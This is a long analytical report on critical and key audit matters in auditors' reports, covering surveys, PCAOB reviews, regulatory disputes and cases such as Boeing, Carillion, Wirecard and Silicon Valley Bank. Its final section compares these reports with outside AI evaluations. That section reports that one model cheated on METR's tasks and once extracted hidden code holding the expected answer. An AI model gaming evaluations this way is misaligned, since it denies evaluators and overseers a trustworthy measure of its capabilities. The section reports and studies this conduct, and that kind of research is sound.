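The tax and goodwill studies found that accounts improved, at least for a while, in the areas that auditors named. Managers relied less on tax expense to meet forecasts and wrote off goodwill sooner. If licensing were common in real audits, accounts in those areas should have got worse. But the studies cover only the final accounts, so managers may have become more cautious before the audit began while auditors became less demanding about the problems that remained.

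The two effects could also cancel out, which could explain why most studies of average accruals have found no effect. Regulators could separate the two by using audit files to compare the adjustments auditors proposed, and how many they waived, before and after an estimate became a KAM.

So far, there is much better evidence that the disciplining effect changes what companies write than that it changes how they behave. Burke and colleagues, Drake and colleagues, and Fuller and colleagues, who ran an experiment, all found that managers revise or add to their disclosures. The only clear sign of restraint in the reported numbers was in American tax expense, and it faded within a year. The claim that British audits improved failed to replicate. The evidence for the licensing effect comes mainly from a single experiment, which is enough to take the risk seriously but not to conclude that the effect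 has weakened real audits.

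## Surveys and official reviews

In US surveys, most investors who had read critical audit matters (CAMs) said they used them, while auditors and companies said the requirement had cost little and changed little. Investors' representatives want CAMs to be more informative. Audit firms want to keep them as they are, and some finance executives ask whether they serve any purpose.

The PCAOB has published two reviews of the requirement. *Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2020) covers large companies, meaning those with at least $700 million of publicly held shares. The second review, published in December 2022, adds smaller companies. For each review, PCAOB staff surveyed investors, audit firms and the partners in charge of individual audits. They also interviewed audit committee chairs and finance executives, and analysed share prices, audit fees and audit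 hours.

| | 2020 review | 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who completed the survey | 97 | 53 |
| Investors who had heard of CAMs | 63% | 76% |
| Investors who had seen a CAM | 31% | 57% |
| Audit partners who completed the survey | 902 | 920 |
| Share of audit hours spent on CAMs | About 1% | 1.1% at large companies, 1.6% at smaller ones |
| Partners who changed audit procedures because of CAMs | 3% | Under 1% at smaller companies |
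| Partners who saw the company change its disclosures because of CAMs | 39% | 25% at large companies, 23% at smaller ones |

### What investors said

The investors in both surveys analysed individual companies' finances or governance, so they were more likely than most shareholders to open an audit report. But in spring 2022, nearly three years after the rule took effect, 43% of those who replied had never seen a CAM.

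The share who had seen one rose from 31% to 57% between the surveys, but each figure represents only about 30 people. If both groups were random samples, the increase would be too large to attribute to chance. But investors chose whether to reply, and by 2022 those who had never heard of CAMs may have been less inclined to answer questions about them.

Of the investors who had read CAMs by 2022, 80% used them to identify risks at a company, 60% to understand management's disclosures better, and 56% to focus on key reporting issues. Sixty percent thought CAMs gave enough detail about the audit, 44% found them easy to understand, and 40% thought they were tailored to the audit.

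These percentages probably describe 25 people, because no other number up to 30 produces all of them after rounding. If so, 20 readers used CAMs to identify risks and 10 thought the CAMs were tailored. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 61% to 91% for the first group and from 23% to 59% for the second.

In the 2020 survey, 72% of respondents considered CAMs at least "somewhat" tailored. Most of these respondents had never seen a CAM before and were judging two examples that the PCAOB had shown them, so a comparison with this figure does not show that the writing got worse.

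In 2020, eight of the 21 investors who answered said they would use CAMs in future, four said they might and nine said they would not. Two years later, 17 of 24 said they would and seven said they would not. Those in favor mostly wanted help in finding risky areas and questions to ask management. Those against said that CAMs were too general or repeated what the company had already disclosed. Researchers also found such repetition when they traced the risks that British auditors reported back to earlier company documents.

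When the PCAOB asked how auditors could make CAMs more useful, 21 investors made suggestions. They wanted more specific wording, and some wanted auditors' views of the company's assumptions or the results of audit tests, both of which are optional under US rules.

### What auditors and companies said

Very few partners said that CAMs had affected how they audited. This is consistent with the studies that found no general improvement in audit quality, but partners also had a reason not to report an effect. Admitting that they had tested an estimate more thoroughly because the public would read about it would imply that their earlier tests had fallen short. One finance executive, however, told the PCAOB that the company's auditor had used a specialist for the first time on a matter that became a CAM, and had billed the company for the extra work.

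In 2020, fewer than 2% of partners said CAMs had constrained what they told audit committees, and 41% said communication had improved. At smaller companies, 32% later reported an improvement and 66% no real effect. Critics of the rule had predicted that managers and audit committees would become less candid with auditors, but none of the 12 audit committee chairs interviewed for the first review thought CAMs had harmed their discussions with auditors. Chairs interviewed by the PCAOB in 2024 said CAMs were among the subjects they spent the most time discussing with their auditors.

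This is good evidence that the formal conversations continued. It is weaker evidence about how open managers were, because the partner and the committee chair might not know if a manager kept quiet about a doubtful contract to avoid publicity.

Respondents disagreed about how much companies had changed their own disclosures. Between 23% and 39% of partners saw changes, and in the second survey they mostly described extra detail or small adjustments to match the wording of a CAM. Some committee chairs said the notes had become more robust. None of the finance executives interviewed in either round reported a significant change, but several had compared their planned disclosures with the auditor's draft.

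These accounts are compatible with the finding by Burke and colleagues that companies significantly changed the notes their CAMs refer to. A computer comparison of thousands of notes can detect a consistent pattern of small edits, even if each executive considers their own edit trivial.

In the 2020 survey, 139 partners added comments, and 67 of them thought CAMs offered readers little value. That is about half of those who commented but only 7% of all the partners who replied, and people with complaints may be more likely to comment. Another 19 had felt pressure to report at least one CAM when they did not think any matter qualified. Seven said their audit committees strongly preferred CAMs like those of other companies in the industry. Senior auditors had told Griffith and colleagues about similar pressures.

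### What the requirement cost

Audit firms did most of the work of introducing CAMs before the first ones appeared. By April 2020, the four largest firms had spent an average of 23,000 hours each on guidance, review procedures and other preparation, more than half of it partners' time, and another 14,600 hours each on staff training. Four other firms with at least 15 large clients had spent an average of 3,700 hours on preparation and 3,100 on training. PCAOB staff valued this time at about $6.5 million for each of the largest firms and $1 million for each of the others.

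A year later, the totals at the four largest firms had reached 26,300 and 15,500 hours, an increase of only about 11%. That is an average of about 51 hours per listed client since preparations began. Ten smaller firms had spent only about 13 hours per client. Most of their clients came under the rule 18 months later than large companies, and some of the firms said the delay had helped them. However, some firms had trouble documenting why each eligible matter was or was not a CAM, and others had trouble writing clear and useful descriptions.

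The cost of a single audit is less certain. Half of the partners auditing large companies said CAMs took less time in the second year, and 34% said they took the same time. The PCAOB's statistical analysis found no increase in fees or hours at large companies in the first year, but at smaller companies fees rose by 3.0% and audit hours by 6.6%.

The PCAOB attributes the difference to fixed costs, since a little extra work is a larger share of a small audit. But partners at smaller companies estimated that CAMs took only 1.6% of their hours. In a 2,000-hour audit, that would be 32 hours, whereas a 6.6% increase would be 132. Partners may have underestimated the time, or the statistical estimate may include work unrelated to CAMs. New PCAOB standards on auditing estimates and using specialists took effect at the same time, and auditors were also dealing with the pandemic. In any case, almost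 all the finance executives interviewed called the cost inconsequential.

### Why reported use and share prices differ

In both reviews, PCAOB staff looked for evidence that share prices responded to CAMs and found none on average. This is consistent with the accounts of investors who said they used CAMs to identify risks, because an investor can use a CAM without making a trade that affects the price. For example, an analyst might read a CAM about goodwill, check that her forecast already allows for a write-off, and leave her holding unchanged.

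The interviews with companies are harder to reconcile with the surveys. Investors said that CAMs gave them questions for management, yet no executive or committee chair in either round had received direct feedback from investors about CAMs. This was unsurprising in the first round, which ended in February 2020, only months after the first CAMs appeared, but the second round continued until March 2022. An investor might ask about an estimate without mentioning that a CAM had prompted the question, and the PCAOB interviewed people from only about a dozen companies each time. Still, the investors who volunteered for the surveys may have been unusually interested in CAMs, or may have described what they intended to do rather than what they had done.

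In a survey by the Center for Audit Quality (2025), the policy body for US audit firms, 89% of investors said they were very or extremely satisfied with the transparency of the audit process. Such answers need caution, because institutional investors also said they used companies' sustainability reports as often as their annual reports (74% for each). Unless sustainability reports matter that much to investment decisions, some respondents probably overstated what they read. The satisfaction figure also covers audits in general, not CAMs specifically.

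The PCAOB suggested in 2022 that investors might still be learning how to use CAMs. Colleen Honigsberg, a professor at Stanford Law School, gave a reason to doubt this when she summarised the research for the PCAOB's investor advisers in June 2023. Evidence indicated that the number of CAMs in a report was meaningful at first, but it seemed to lose its meaning as auditors settled on similar numbers. If investors had been learning, the number should have become more meaningful. She also cited some evidence that CAMs can be informative in particular cases, such as companies that had only just met an earnings target or that many investors were betting against.

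### International and British reviews

The IAASB, which writes the international auditing standards, surveyed people about its new audit report in 2020. Respondents generally supported key audit matters (KAMs), although some found the descriptions too generic. The board kept the core of its KAM standard, ISA 701. Separately, it reconsidered which organisations the KAM requirement should cover, and in 2025 the wording changed from "listed" to "publicly traded" entities. It also revised its going concern standard, so every audit report will have to include a section on the company's ability to stay in business.

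In December 2019, Sir Donald Brydon, a former chairman of the London Stock Exchange Group, recommended more ambitious changes in a review of auditing. The British government had commissioned the review after the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. Brydon wanted auditors to be more open about differences over estimates, perhaps by publishing graduated findings, which place each estimate on a scale from cautious to optimistic. He also wanted each report to follow on from the previous year's, and thought auditors should freely include useful information that the directors had not published.

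The FRC's 2026 standard moves some way toward the first recommendation by requiring key observations where relevant.

### The investors' case for changing the US rule

US auditors face no such requirement, but the Investor Advisory Group, which advises the PCAOB, has been asking for one. After hearing from Honigsberg and three other speakers in June 2023, the group concluded in *Improving Critical Audit Matter Disclosures* that CAMs had fallen short of their purpose.

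Honigsberg compared a year's reports by Muddy Waters and Hindenburg, two short-sellers that publish allegations about the companies they bet against, with those companies' CAMs. None of the accounting and auditing problems in the reports had appeared as a CAM. She acknowledged that short-sellers are an imperfect guide to what investors care about. Some mismatch is also natural because short-sellers look for problems that everyone else has missed and profit if the market believes them. But a complete mismatch suggests that CAMs would be little help to a reader looking for the next accounting scandal.

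She also looked at 65 public companies that filed for bankruptcy in the first quarter of 2023. Only 20 had any CAMs in their audit reports, mainly because most of the others were emerging growth companies, which are exempt.

Martin Baumann, a former chief auditor of the PCAOB, thought that either auditors were not complying with the standard or the standard was at fault. He suggested that inspectors find out which. If auditors were complying, the PCAOB could redefine CAMs as the "more" challenging, subjective or complex matters in an audit, instead of those that were "especially" so.

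The advisory group also wants the PCAOB to delete the phrase about assessing matters "on a relative basis" from its 2019 staff guidance, because those words do not appear in the standard, AS 3101. If goodwill, revenue and tax all required very difficult judgments in the same audit, an auditor who compared them with one another might report only the hardest, even though all three could be CAMs when considered separately.

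The PCAOB had avoided the word "most" in the definition because it might limit auditors to one matter, and the group argues that a relative test has the same effect. But that depends on what the auditor compares each matter with. All three matters would stand out against routine parts of the audit, such as counting cash, so a clearer instruction might work as well as deleting the phrase. The published reports do not show which comparison auditors make, so the group asked inspectors to examine a large number of audit files.

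Some speakers blamed the way CAMs were presented. Jared Goodman of Colorado's public pension fund said CAMs read like legal documents and prompted little discussion among investors. Gary Walsh, a member of the group, noted that Bloomberg's data service offered 1,500 environmental, social and governance measures but nothing on CAMs. Another member, Hal Schroeder, worried about the added cost of reporting more matters.

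In *Most Decision-Useful Critical or Key Audit Matters for 2023* (2024), members of the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group say they want AS 3101 to revise the "especially challenging" wording and to require auditors to report the outcome of their procedures and their key observations. In 2016 the group wanted the PCAOB only to encourage auditors to report such findings, but it now favors a requirement after seeing how few did so.

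The group repeated these complaints in its next report, posted in January 2026. *PCAOB Advisory Group Report Calls for Improved Critical Audit Matters* (Ho, 2026) lists the group's three main requests: auditors should say what they found, write about less routine subjects, and report more matters. The group also suggested adding figures, describing more of the audit procedures, and getting CAMs onto the platforms that investors use for research. It made these points alongside its selection of the year's three most useful reports.

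Of the three main requests, the one for findings has the most support, since both experiments and investors' comments suggest that findings would be useful. The case for more CAMs is weaker, because auditors could meet that request by adding standard paragraphs about revenue and tax. Asking for unusual subjects also has limited value, because the hardest part of many audits is a routine subject.

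### The dispute in 2026

In June 2026 the PCAOB (2026) asked the public which standards it should work on next and listed CAMs as a possible subject. Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time* that the PCAOB was considering changes to AS 3101. It proposed research into why the average number of CAMs keeps falling and whether their content could be more useful. It would also look at difficult matters that fall outside the current definition but might still interest investors.

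The PCAOB (2026) lists 35 letters in response, at least 13 of them from accounting firms. Three came from groups representing investors or investment professionals: members of the Investor Advisory Group, the International Corporate Governance Network and the CFA Institute. The number of letters on each side is a poor measure of opinion because audit firms employ staff to respond to such consultations and most shareholders do not.

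The Center for Audit Quality recommended against a new standard-setting project. According to its newsletter, *Audit Insider* (2026), the center's letter cited evidence that CAMs were meeting their intended objectives. The center asked the PCAOB to prioritize fraud, noncompliance with the law, auditor independence and going concern.

Readers learn from CAMs which parts of the audit required difficult judgment and what the auditor did about them, and the surveys indicate that some investors use this information. But neither of the PCAOB's reviews showed that CAMs had met the objectives of narrowing the gap in knowledge between investors and managers or helping investors judge how far to trust the accounts.

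Large companies went further than the auditors. Financial Executives International's *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment* (2026) is a letter from a committee of about 50 chief accounting officers and controllers, mostly at very large companies. The committee had told the PCAOB in 2020 that every CAM repeated something disclosed elsewhere in the financial statements, and that no investor had asked its members about one. In 2026 it said their experience had not materially changed. It urged the PCAOB to find out whether CAMs help people make decisions, to consider eliminating any requirements that do not, and not to widen the scope of CAMs.

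The executives have a stake in the matter, because a frank CAM can embarrass the company that pays for the audit. But the investor advisers describe CAMs in much the same way, and also complain of repetition and little discussion. The two groups disagree about the cause. The executives doubt that auditors have anything to add to the company's disclosures, while the advisers think auditors leave out much of what they could say.

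The market evidence cannot settle this disagreement because US auditors rarely publish findings, and a fair test would require many of them to do so. British reports under the 2026 standard may come close to providing such a test.

### The PCAOB postpones a decision

Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Updates Agendas for Standard Setting, Research, Rulemaking*, reports that the PCAOB updated its agenda around the start of October. CAMs are not among its standard-setting or research projects, although the PCAOB had added them to its research agenda in November 2023 at the advisory group's urging. The standard-setting projects include the four subjects that the Center for Audit Quality had favored.

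The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* page cites "differing views" about the usefulness of CAMs and the need for further action. Staff will carry out another post-implementation review before deciding whether to pursue research, guidance or a change to the standard. For now, AS 3101 remains unchanged, as the audit firms wanted.

The PCAOB's new comprehensive review is also late. In 2020 the PCAOB planned to publish it in 2024, and in 2022 it changed this to no earlier than 2024. Its *Auditor Reporting* page still lists only the two interim reports. The PCAOB has updated its agenda with events as recent as 19 November 2026, but the agenda gives no date for the review.

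Researchers who can see only the published CAMs cannot tell whether auditors chose the right ones, a problem Honigsberg raised in 2023. The PCAOB has access to audit files, so it could compare the matters auditors reported with those they left out and check whether the omitted ones later led to write-offs or corrected accounts. This would address the problem, whereas another small survey of volunteers would add little.

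## Reports on named companies

In 2025 the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group chose the three most useful descriptions of audit matters in reports on 2024 accounts, which were those for Boeing, Rolls-Royce and the caterer Compass. All three describe the audit in unusual detail, but none of the auditors disclosed whether management's estimate was cautious or optimistic. KPMG had disclosed this for Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts.

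Anyone could nominate a matter, and the group received 20 nominations covering 11 companies. Ho reports in *PCAOB Investor Panel Selects Best Critical, Key Audit Matters of 2024* that 11 of the nominated matters were critical audit matters (CAMs), nine were key audit matters (KAMs) from UK companies, and all 20 came from the four largest audit firms. With so few nominations, the winners are a better guide to what attentive investors like than to what most auditors write.

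### Boeing's fixed-price contracts

Under a fixed-price development contract, Boeing designs and builds a new aircraft for an agreed sum and bears any extra cost. Suppose the price is $5 billion, the expected cost is $4.5 billion, and the company has spent $1.8 billion, or 40% of that cost. It will have recorded 40% of the expected profit, or $200 million. If the expected cost then rises to $5.5 billion, the company must reverse that profit and record the whole expected loss of $500 million at once, which reduces its profit for the year by $700 million. The amount recorded depends on a cost forecast by managers, who may prefer to put off bad news.

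Deloitte's audit report, printed in Boeing's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), names five such contracts, including a refueling tanker, a spacecraft and the new presidential aircraft. The standard would have let Deloitte refer only to "certain development contracts". Deloitte also reported that its auditors visited a work site to compare physical progress with managers' assumptions, questioned engineers, and checked earlier estimates against actual costs. They traced when managers had learned of problems, to judge whether each increase in expected cost was recorded at the right time.

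An anonymous analyst at a large asset manager nominated this CAM and Boeing's two others. The analyst said the detail gave investors a more nuanced understanding of the contracts and showed shareholders what their audit fees paid for.

Deloitte did not publish its results, however. It wrote that it had evaluated the range of reasonably possible outcomes and "where management set its point estimate within the range", but did not disclose where the estimate fell. In the CAM on the 737 airliner, it wrote that it had calculated how further production delays would affect the program's profit margin, but did not give the result. Deloitte was free to publish these results, which would have answered investors' main question.

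### Rolls-Royce's long-term contracts

Airlines pay Rolls-Royce to maintain their engines, often at a set rate for each hour flown. The contracts last eight to 15 years, and the profit for any one year depends on forecasts of flying hours and repair costs over the whole period. A small change in a forecast can therefore have a large effect on one year's results.

In Rolls-Royce's *Report on the audit of the financial statements*, PwC describes well over a dozen procedures for this matter. The auditors attended meetings with the managers of engine programs, compared forecast flying hours with industry data, and asked senior engineers whether planned cost reductions were achievable. They also tested how sensitive the figures were to further trouble with the Trent 1000, an engine with known faults. PwC concluded that management's estimates were "materially appropriate" in the context of the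 financial statements as a whole.

Elizabeth Mooney, a former partner at the investment group Capital, nominated the matter. She said knowing which judgments the auditor had challenged helped her forecast earnings and cash flow. She also valued the conclusion, because investors want the auditor's view of the accounts. But she wanted PwC to also say whether the estimates were at the low or high end of its acceptable range.

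The word "materially" also leaves room for large errors. PwC set materiality for the group at £178 million, up from £93 million the year before. Revenue had grown, but PwC had also raised materiality from about 0.6% of revenue to about 1.0%. At the old percentage, it would have been about £107 million. PwC's conclusion is therefore compatible with an error of more than £100 million, which readers can work out only because UK rules require auditors to disclose materiality.

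### Compass's tax provisions

Compass operates in many countries, and their tax authorities sometimes dispute how it divides its profits between them. It sets money aside for the disputes it may lose. KPMG's *Independent Auditor's Report to the members of Compass Group PLC* (2024) lists these provisions at $235 million, down from $261 million in 2023 and about twice the audit's materiality figure of $113 million. KPMG considered the risk similar to the previous year's.

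KPMG explained that it had tested the provisions directly instead of relying on Compass's controls because there were few provisions to test. It had read letters from tax authorities and the advice Compass had received from outside experts. It also listed the subjects it had discussed with the audit committee and said that predicting how the authorities' investigations would end had required the most judgment.

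Jared Goodman, a portfolio manager at Colorado's public pension fund, nominated the matter. He said Compass's KAMs told a story, used numbers and explained how difficult the audit was, while many others were "legalese and hedging language". He chose the KAM on tax because investors are not tax experts. Ho adds that Goodman considered UK audit reports the best in the world and complained that American CAMs seemed to serve management.

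Goodman also praised KPMG for reporting four KAMs, though KPMG included one of them, the parent company's investment in its subsidiaries, because the investment was large. KPMG labelled it "low risk, high value", and it involved no area of particular judgment.

KPMG gave its result for the tax provisions as "acceptable", as it did for the other three matters. Goodman wanted to know how confident the auditor was and what had concerned it.

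KPMG dropped the tax KAM the following year. Its *Independent Auditor's Report to the members of Compass Group PLC* (2025) explains that the range of possible outcomes was no longer large enough to be significant, although KPMG had continued to test the provisions. The report also explains why KPMG removed a KAM about two acquisitions, leaving two KAMs. Without these explanations, a reader would not know whether the audit had become easier or KPMG was disclosing less. US auditors could give similar explanations without any change to their rules.

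### KPMG's graded findings

KPMG's report on Rolls-Royce's 2013 accounts had gone further. For each risk, KPMG described the risk and its own response, and added a passage headed "our findings". Kishnadwala (2015) reproduces the report in *From published accounts*.

The risk about profit on long-term maintenance contracts was much the same as the one PwC described 11 years later. KPMG disclosed that it had found weaknesses in the company's controls and had done more detailed testing than planned. It found no significant errors in calculation, and judged that the estimates had led to "mildly cautious profit recognition". Daimler also had the right to sell Rolls-Royce its half of an engine business the two companies owned together, and Rolls-Royce had to record the likely price as a liability. KPMG called that figure acceptable but mildly optimistic, so the liability was somewhat lower than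 it might have been. KPMG described several other estimates as "balanced".

Tony Cates (2014), then KPMG's head of audit in the UK, argued in *Audit reports* that calling an estimate acceptable would be of little value, because a clean opinion already implies that. He said a useful finding had to indicate where in a range the estimate lay, and that this was easier for an estimate than for a choice between accounting treatments.

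The table sets KPMG's early findings beside those in the reports that investors praised in 2025. New World Resources was a mining company.

| Accounts | Auditor | Subject | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, 2013 | KPMG | Profit on maintenance contracts | Mildly cautious |
| Rolls-Royce, 2013 | KPMG | Daimler's right to sell | Acceptable but mildly optimistic |
| New World Resources, 2013 | KPMG | Cost of closing and restoring mines | Acceptable but mildly optimistic |
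| Rolls-Royce, 2024 | PwC | Long-term contracts | Materially appropriate |
| Compass, 2024 | KPMG | Tax provisions | Acceptable |
| Boeing, 2024 | Deloitte | Fixed-price contracts | None |

Mooney was therefore asking in 2025 for something Rolls-Royce's shareholders had received in 2014. On Compass, KPMG gave the kind of one-word result that its head of audit had dismissed ten years earlier.

KPMG's grades, such as "mildly optimistic", also gave a direction but no amount, so an investor could not correct the figure. Grades would be most useful when compared over several years. Suppose an auditor would accept a provision anywhere from £400 million to £500 million. If managers lower it from £475 million to £425 million, profit rises by £50 million and the auditor can give a clean opinion both times. Readers could tell that some of the growth in profit came from the estimate if the grade changed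 from cautious to optimistic, but not if the auditor called the provision "acceptable" both times.

### How far grading spread

Investors liked KPMG's experiment of including its findings in the Rolls-Royce audit report. CFA Institute's *The “Rolls Royce” of Auditors’ Reports* (2014) called the report the star of a two-day PCAOB meeting on audit reporting. In September 2014 KPMG offered to include findings in the audit report of any client that wanted them. In *Sharing audit insights*, Collins and Cates (2014) expected many companies to volunteer, and said that 80% of respondents to a KPMG survey wanted audit reports to include findings.

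Few companies signed up, as the FRC later recorded. KPMG considered its findings confidential, so it could not publish them without the company's agreement. It asked companies to decide before the final audit began, so that they could not see their grades first. But managers usually know whether their estimates are optimistic, and those with the most optimistic estimates had the least reason to sign up. A voluntary scheme was therefore likely to miss the companies whose grades investors would most want to see.

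Collins and Cates expected the EU's audit rules to revive graduated findings from 2016. Those rules require key observations only "where relevant", and findings that say only "acceptable" have remained common, appearing even in a prize-winning report. The Brydon review suggested graduated findings in 2019. The analyst Peter Reilly then told ACCA (2020), the accountants' professional body, that they could be "really useful" if they also showed how sensitive the estimate was to its main assumptions. The FRC's 2026 guidance suggests graduated findings but does not require them.

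### Whether a grade is a separate opinion

The profession's main objection to grades is that a grade looks like an opinion on a single item. If an auditor calls the tax provision "balanced", a reader may assume that the auditor examined tax more precisely than it did, and a court may later agree with the reader. KPMG addressed this in 2013 by stating that it was not expressing an opinion on any individual risk.

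The objection has some merit for "balanced", which sounds like approval. It is weaker for "mildly optimistic", which nobody would mistake for a guarantee. It applies better to the terms auditors now prefer, "materially appropriate" and "acceptable", which are closer to the language of an audit opinion than grades are and tell the reader less. An auditor that compares management's figure with its own range already has a view of where the figure lies, so publishing that view need not require more testing.

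Cates also worried that boards might move their estimates toward the middle of the range to avoid a published grade that made them look unusual. The auditor's judgment would then replace the board's. Investors might welcome less optimistic estimates, but the pressure could also push a company with good reasons for an unusual estimate toward a less accurate one.

### Learning from failures

Audit reports on companies that later collapsed are easy to misread because people choose them after learning the outcome. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 companies have a KAM about revenue. Ten of the 1,000 collapse because they overstated revenue, and eight of those ten had the KAM. Someone who studied only the failures would conclude that KAMs gave warning in 80% of cases. But 592 other companies had the same KAM and survived, so the collapse rate among companies with the KAM was about 1.3%, compared with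 1% among all companies.

The auditor can also name the right area and audit it badly. Carillion is the clearest example.

### Carillion

KPMG gave Carillion, a British construction and services company, a clean opinion on its 2016 accounts in March 2017. The audit report highlighted the recognition of revenue and profit on contracts, and the value of goodwill. In July 2017 Carillion announced that it expected to lose £845 million on its contracts, nearly six times its reported pre-tax profit for 2016. It went into liquidation in January 2018.

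The matters KPMG named therefore included the main cause of Carillion's failure. A shareholder could have learned from the report that contract profits depended on difficult judgments, as they do at almost every construction company, but not that Carillion's judgments were far too optimistic.

Neither heading covered Carillion's arrangement under which banks paid its suppliers early and Carillion repaid the banks later. The rating agency Moody's afterwards said this had kept almost £500 million of borrowing out of the company's reported debt.

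In October 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million over its Carillion audits and found that the auditors had failed to challenge managers' judgments even when these seemed unreasonable. Other KPMG audits from the same period also had problems. Hinks (2018), in *Watchdog spotlights KPMG for ‘deterioration’ in audit quality*, reports that the FRC wanted more than limited improvements in half of the firm's audits of large listed companies, up from 35% a year earlier.

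Investors could not have learned this from KPMG's description of its work on the contracts, because a list of procedures reads the same whether the auditor pressed managers hard or accepted their first answer. A graded finding might not have helped either, because an auditor that had failed to challenge the estimates could have called them balanced in good faith.

In 2022 a tribunal fined KPMG £14.4 million because some of its staff had given FRC inspectors false or misleading documents, including documents about the 2016 Carillion audit. Inspecting audit files is still the best way to check whether an auditor chose and tested the right matters, but inspectors need ways to detect records that the audit team created after the audit.

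### Wirecard

In April 2019 EY gave the German payments company Wirecard a clean opinion on its 2018 accounts. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably did not exist. Trustees were supposed to be holding the money in accounts in Asia on Wirecard's behalf. The company filed for insolvency within days of the admission.

Auditors select key audit matters by how hard they are to audit, so they may leave out an easy item even if it conceals a fraud. Cash usually requires little judgment because an auditor can normally write to the bank and ask for the balance, so it seldom stands out beside goodwill or revenue. Wirecard's cash was unusual because it involved trustees, but an auditor who was satisfied with the trustees' documents might not have considered it difficult.

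The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that EY had for several years relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard, and had not asked the bank in Singapore directly. A KAM about the trustee accounts could have alerted a skeptical reader only if EY had disclosed who confirmed the balances. Investors would have been reassured to read only that EY had obtained confirmation. If EY had written that the confirmation came from the trustee, the short-sellers and journalists already examining the company closely might have questioned it.

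In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public interest entities. As with Carillion, the auditor had accepted inadequate evidence, and a description of that evidence could be no more reliable than the evidence itself.

### Silicon Valley Bank

KPMG signed its report on the parent company of Silicon Valley Bank on 24 February 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later. The report contained a CAM about credit losses, but bad loans did not cause the failure. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and those bonds lost value as rates rose.

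A ten-year bond that cost $100 and pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 if new bonds pay 4%. The owner still gets the full $100 after ten years, so accounting rules let a bank keep the bond at cost if it intends to hold the bond to maturity and is able to. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank carried about $91 billion of bonds at cost. Their market value was about $76 billion, and the difference of about $15 billion was nearly as large as the company's equity of about $16 billion.

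The bonds made up more than 40% of the company's assets, so they clearly related to a material account. KPMG probably also had to raise them with the audit committee, because auditors must discuss significant accounting policies and risks with it. Whether the bonds were a CAM therefore depends on the last condition, that auditing them involved especially difficult judgment.

The unrealised loss was not especially difficult to measure, because most of the bonds had government backing and market prices were easy to obtain. Judged on measurement alone, the loss was not a CAM, however large it was. The definition depends on how hard a matter is to audit, so a risk that is easy to calculate may not qualify.

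Deciding whether the bank could hold the bonds to maturity was harder, because it depended on whether depositors would leave their money in. More than 90% of deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies that were spending their cash quickly. Deposits had already fallen during 2022. But the bank could borrow against its bonds, and few people expected customers to withdraw $42 billion in a single day, as they did on 9 March. KPMG has defended its audit.

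This judgment probably qualified as a critical audit matter, because it involved a forecast of customers' behavior and a wrong answer could have wiped out almost all the company's equity. But an auditor who found the bank's plans and sources of borrowing convincing in February could have concluded in good faith that the question was not "especially" challenging. It is much easier to call the judgment difficult after the run than before it. KPMG's files should record its reasoning.

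The bank had published the bonds' market value in its accounts, so a CAM would not have revealed the loss. It could have drawn attention to the connection between the loss and the deposits, which readers otherwise had to make for themselves. That might have prompted investors to question managers, or it might have started the run two weeks earlier. A bank's auditor has to consider that a public warning about depositors leaving could cause them to leave, but AS 3101 does not let the auditor omit a CAM for that reason. A CAM published a year earlier, when the losses were still small, would have carried much less risk, but an auditor would then have had far less reason to find the judgment difficult.

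## What this suggests for reports by outside AI evaluators

Unlike most auditors, some outside evaluators of AI models already publish what they found on each point, how sure they were, and whether the developer cut anything from the text. No general rule requires this, and developers have often kept the right to block some or all of a report.

### What evaluators publish now

METR, a nonprofit research group, is one of the most active outside AI evaluators. Others include Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR mainly tests whether models can carry out long technical tasks on their own, partly because a model that could do AI research unaided might advance AI too fast for safety work to keep up. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with the developer.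 METR takes no payment for this work, but developers give it model access and free tokens, the units of text they normally charge customers for.

METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had given METR the final model, a "railfree" version of it, the model's unedited written reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, and in one case it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

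| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

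METR's account of the cheating is in effect a key audit matter (KAM). Most readers probably expected METR's conclusion, much as investors expect a clean opinion, but they could not have guessed that the main measurement had failed and that METR had relied on other evidence instead, some of it from the developer.

An earlier report shows how quickly the measurement had become less precise. In November 2025 METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at two hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range was less than five times the bottom, compared with eight times for GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard method and almost 900 times if METR discarded the cheating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the problem extends beyond one model.

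METR also reviews what developers write about their own models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades five claims that METR considered central to Anthropic's argument. METR defined a "significant issue" as one that leaves real doubt about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion, and a "critical issue" as one that would make METR disagree with that conclusion. It found significant issues in the reasoning behind three claims and no critical issues. It agreed with four claims and was uncertain about the other, which was that ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

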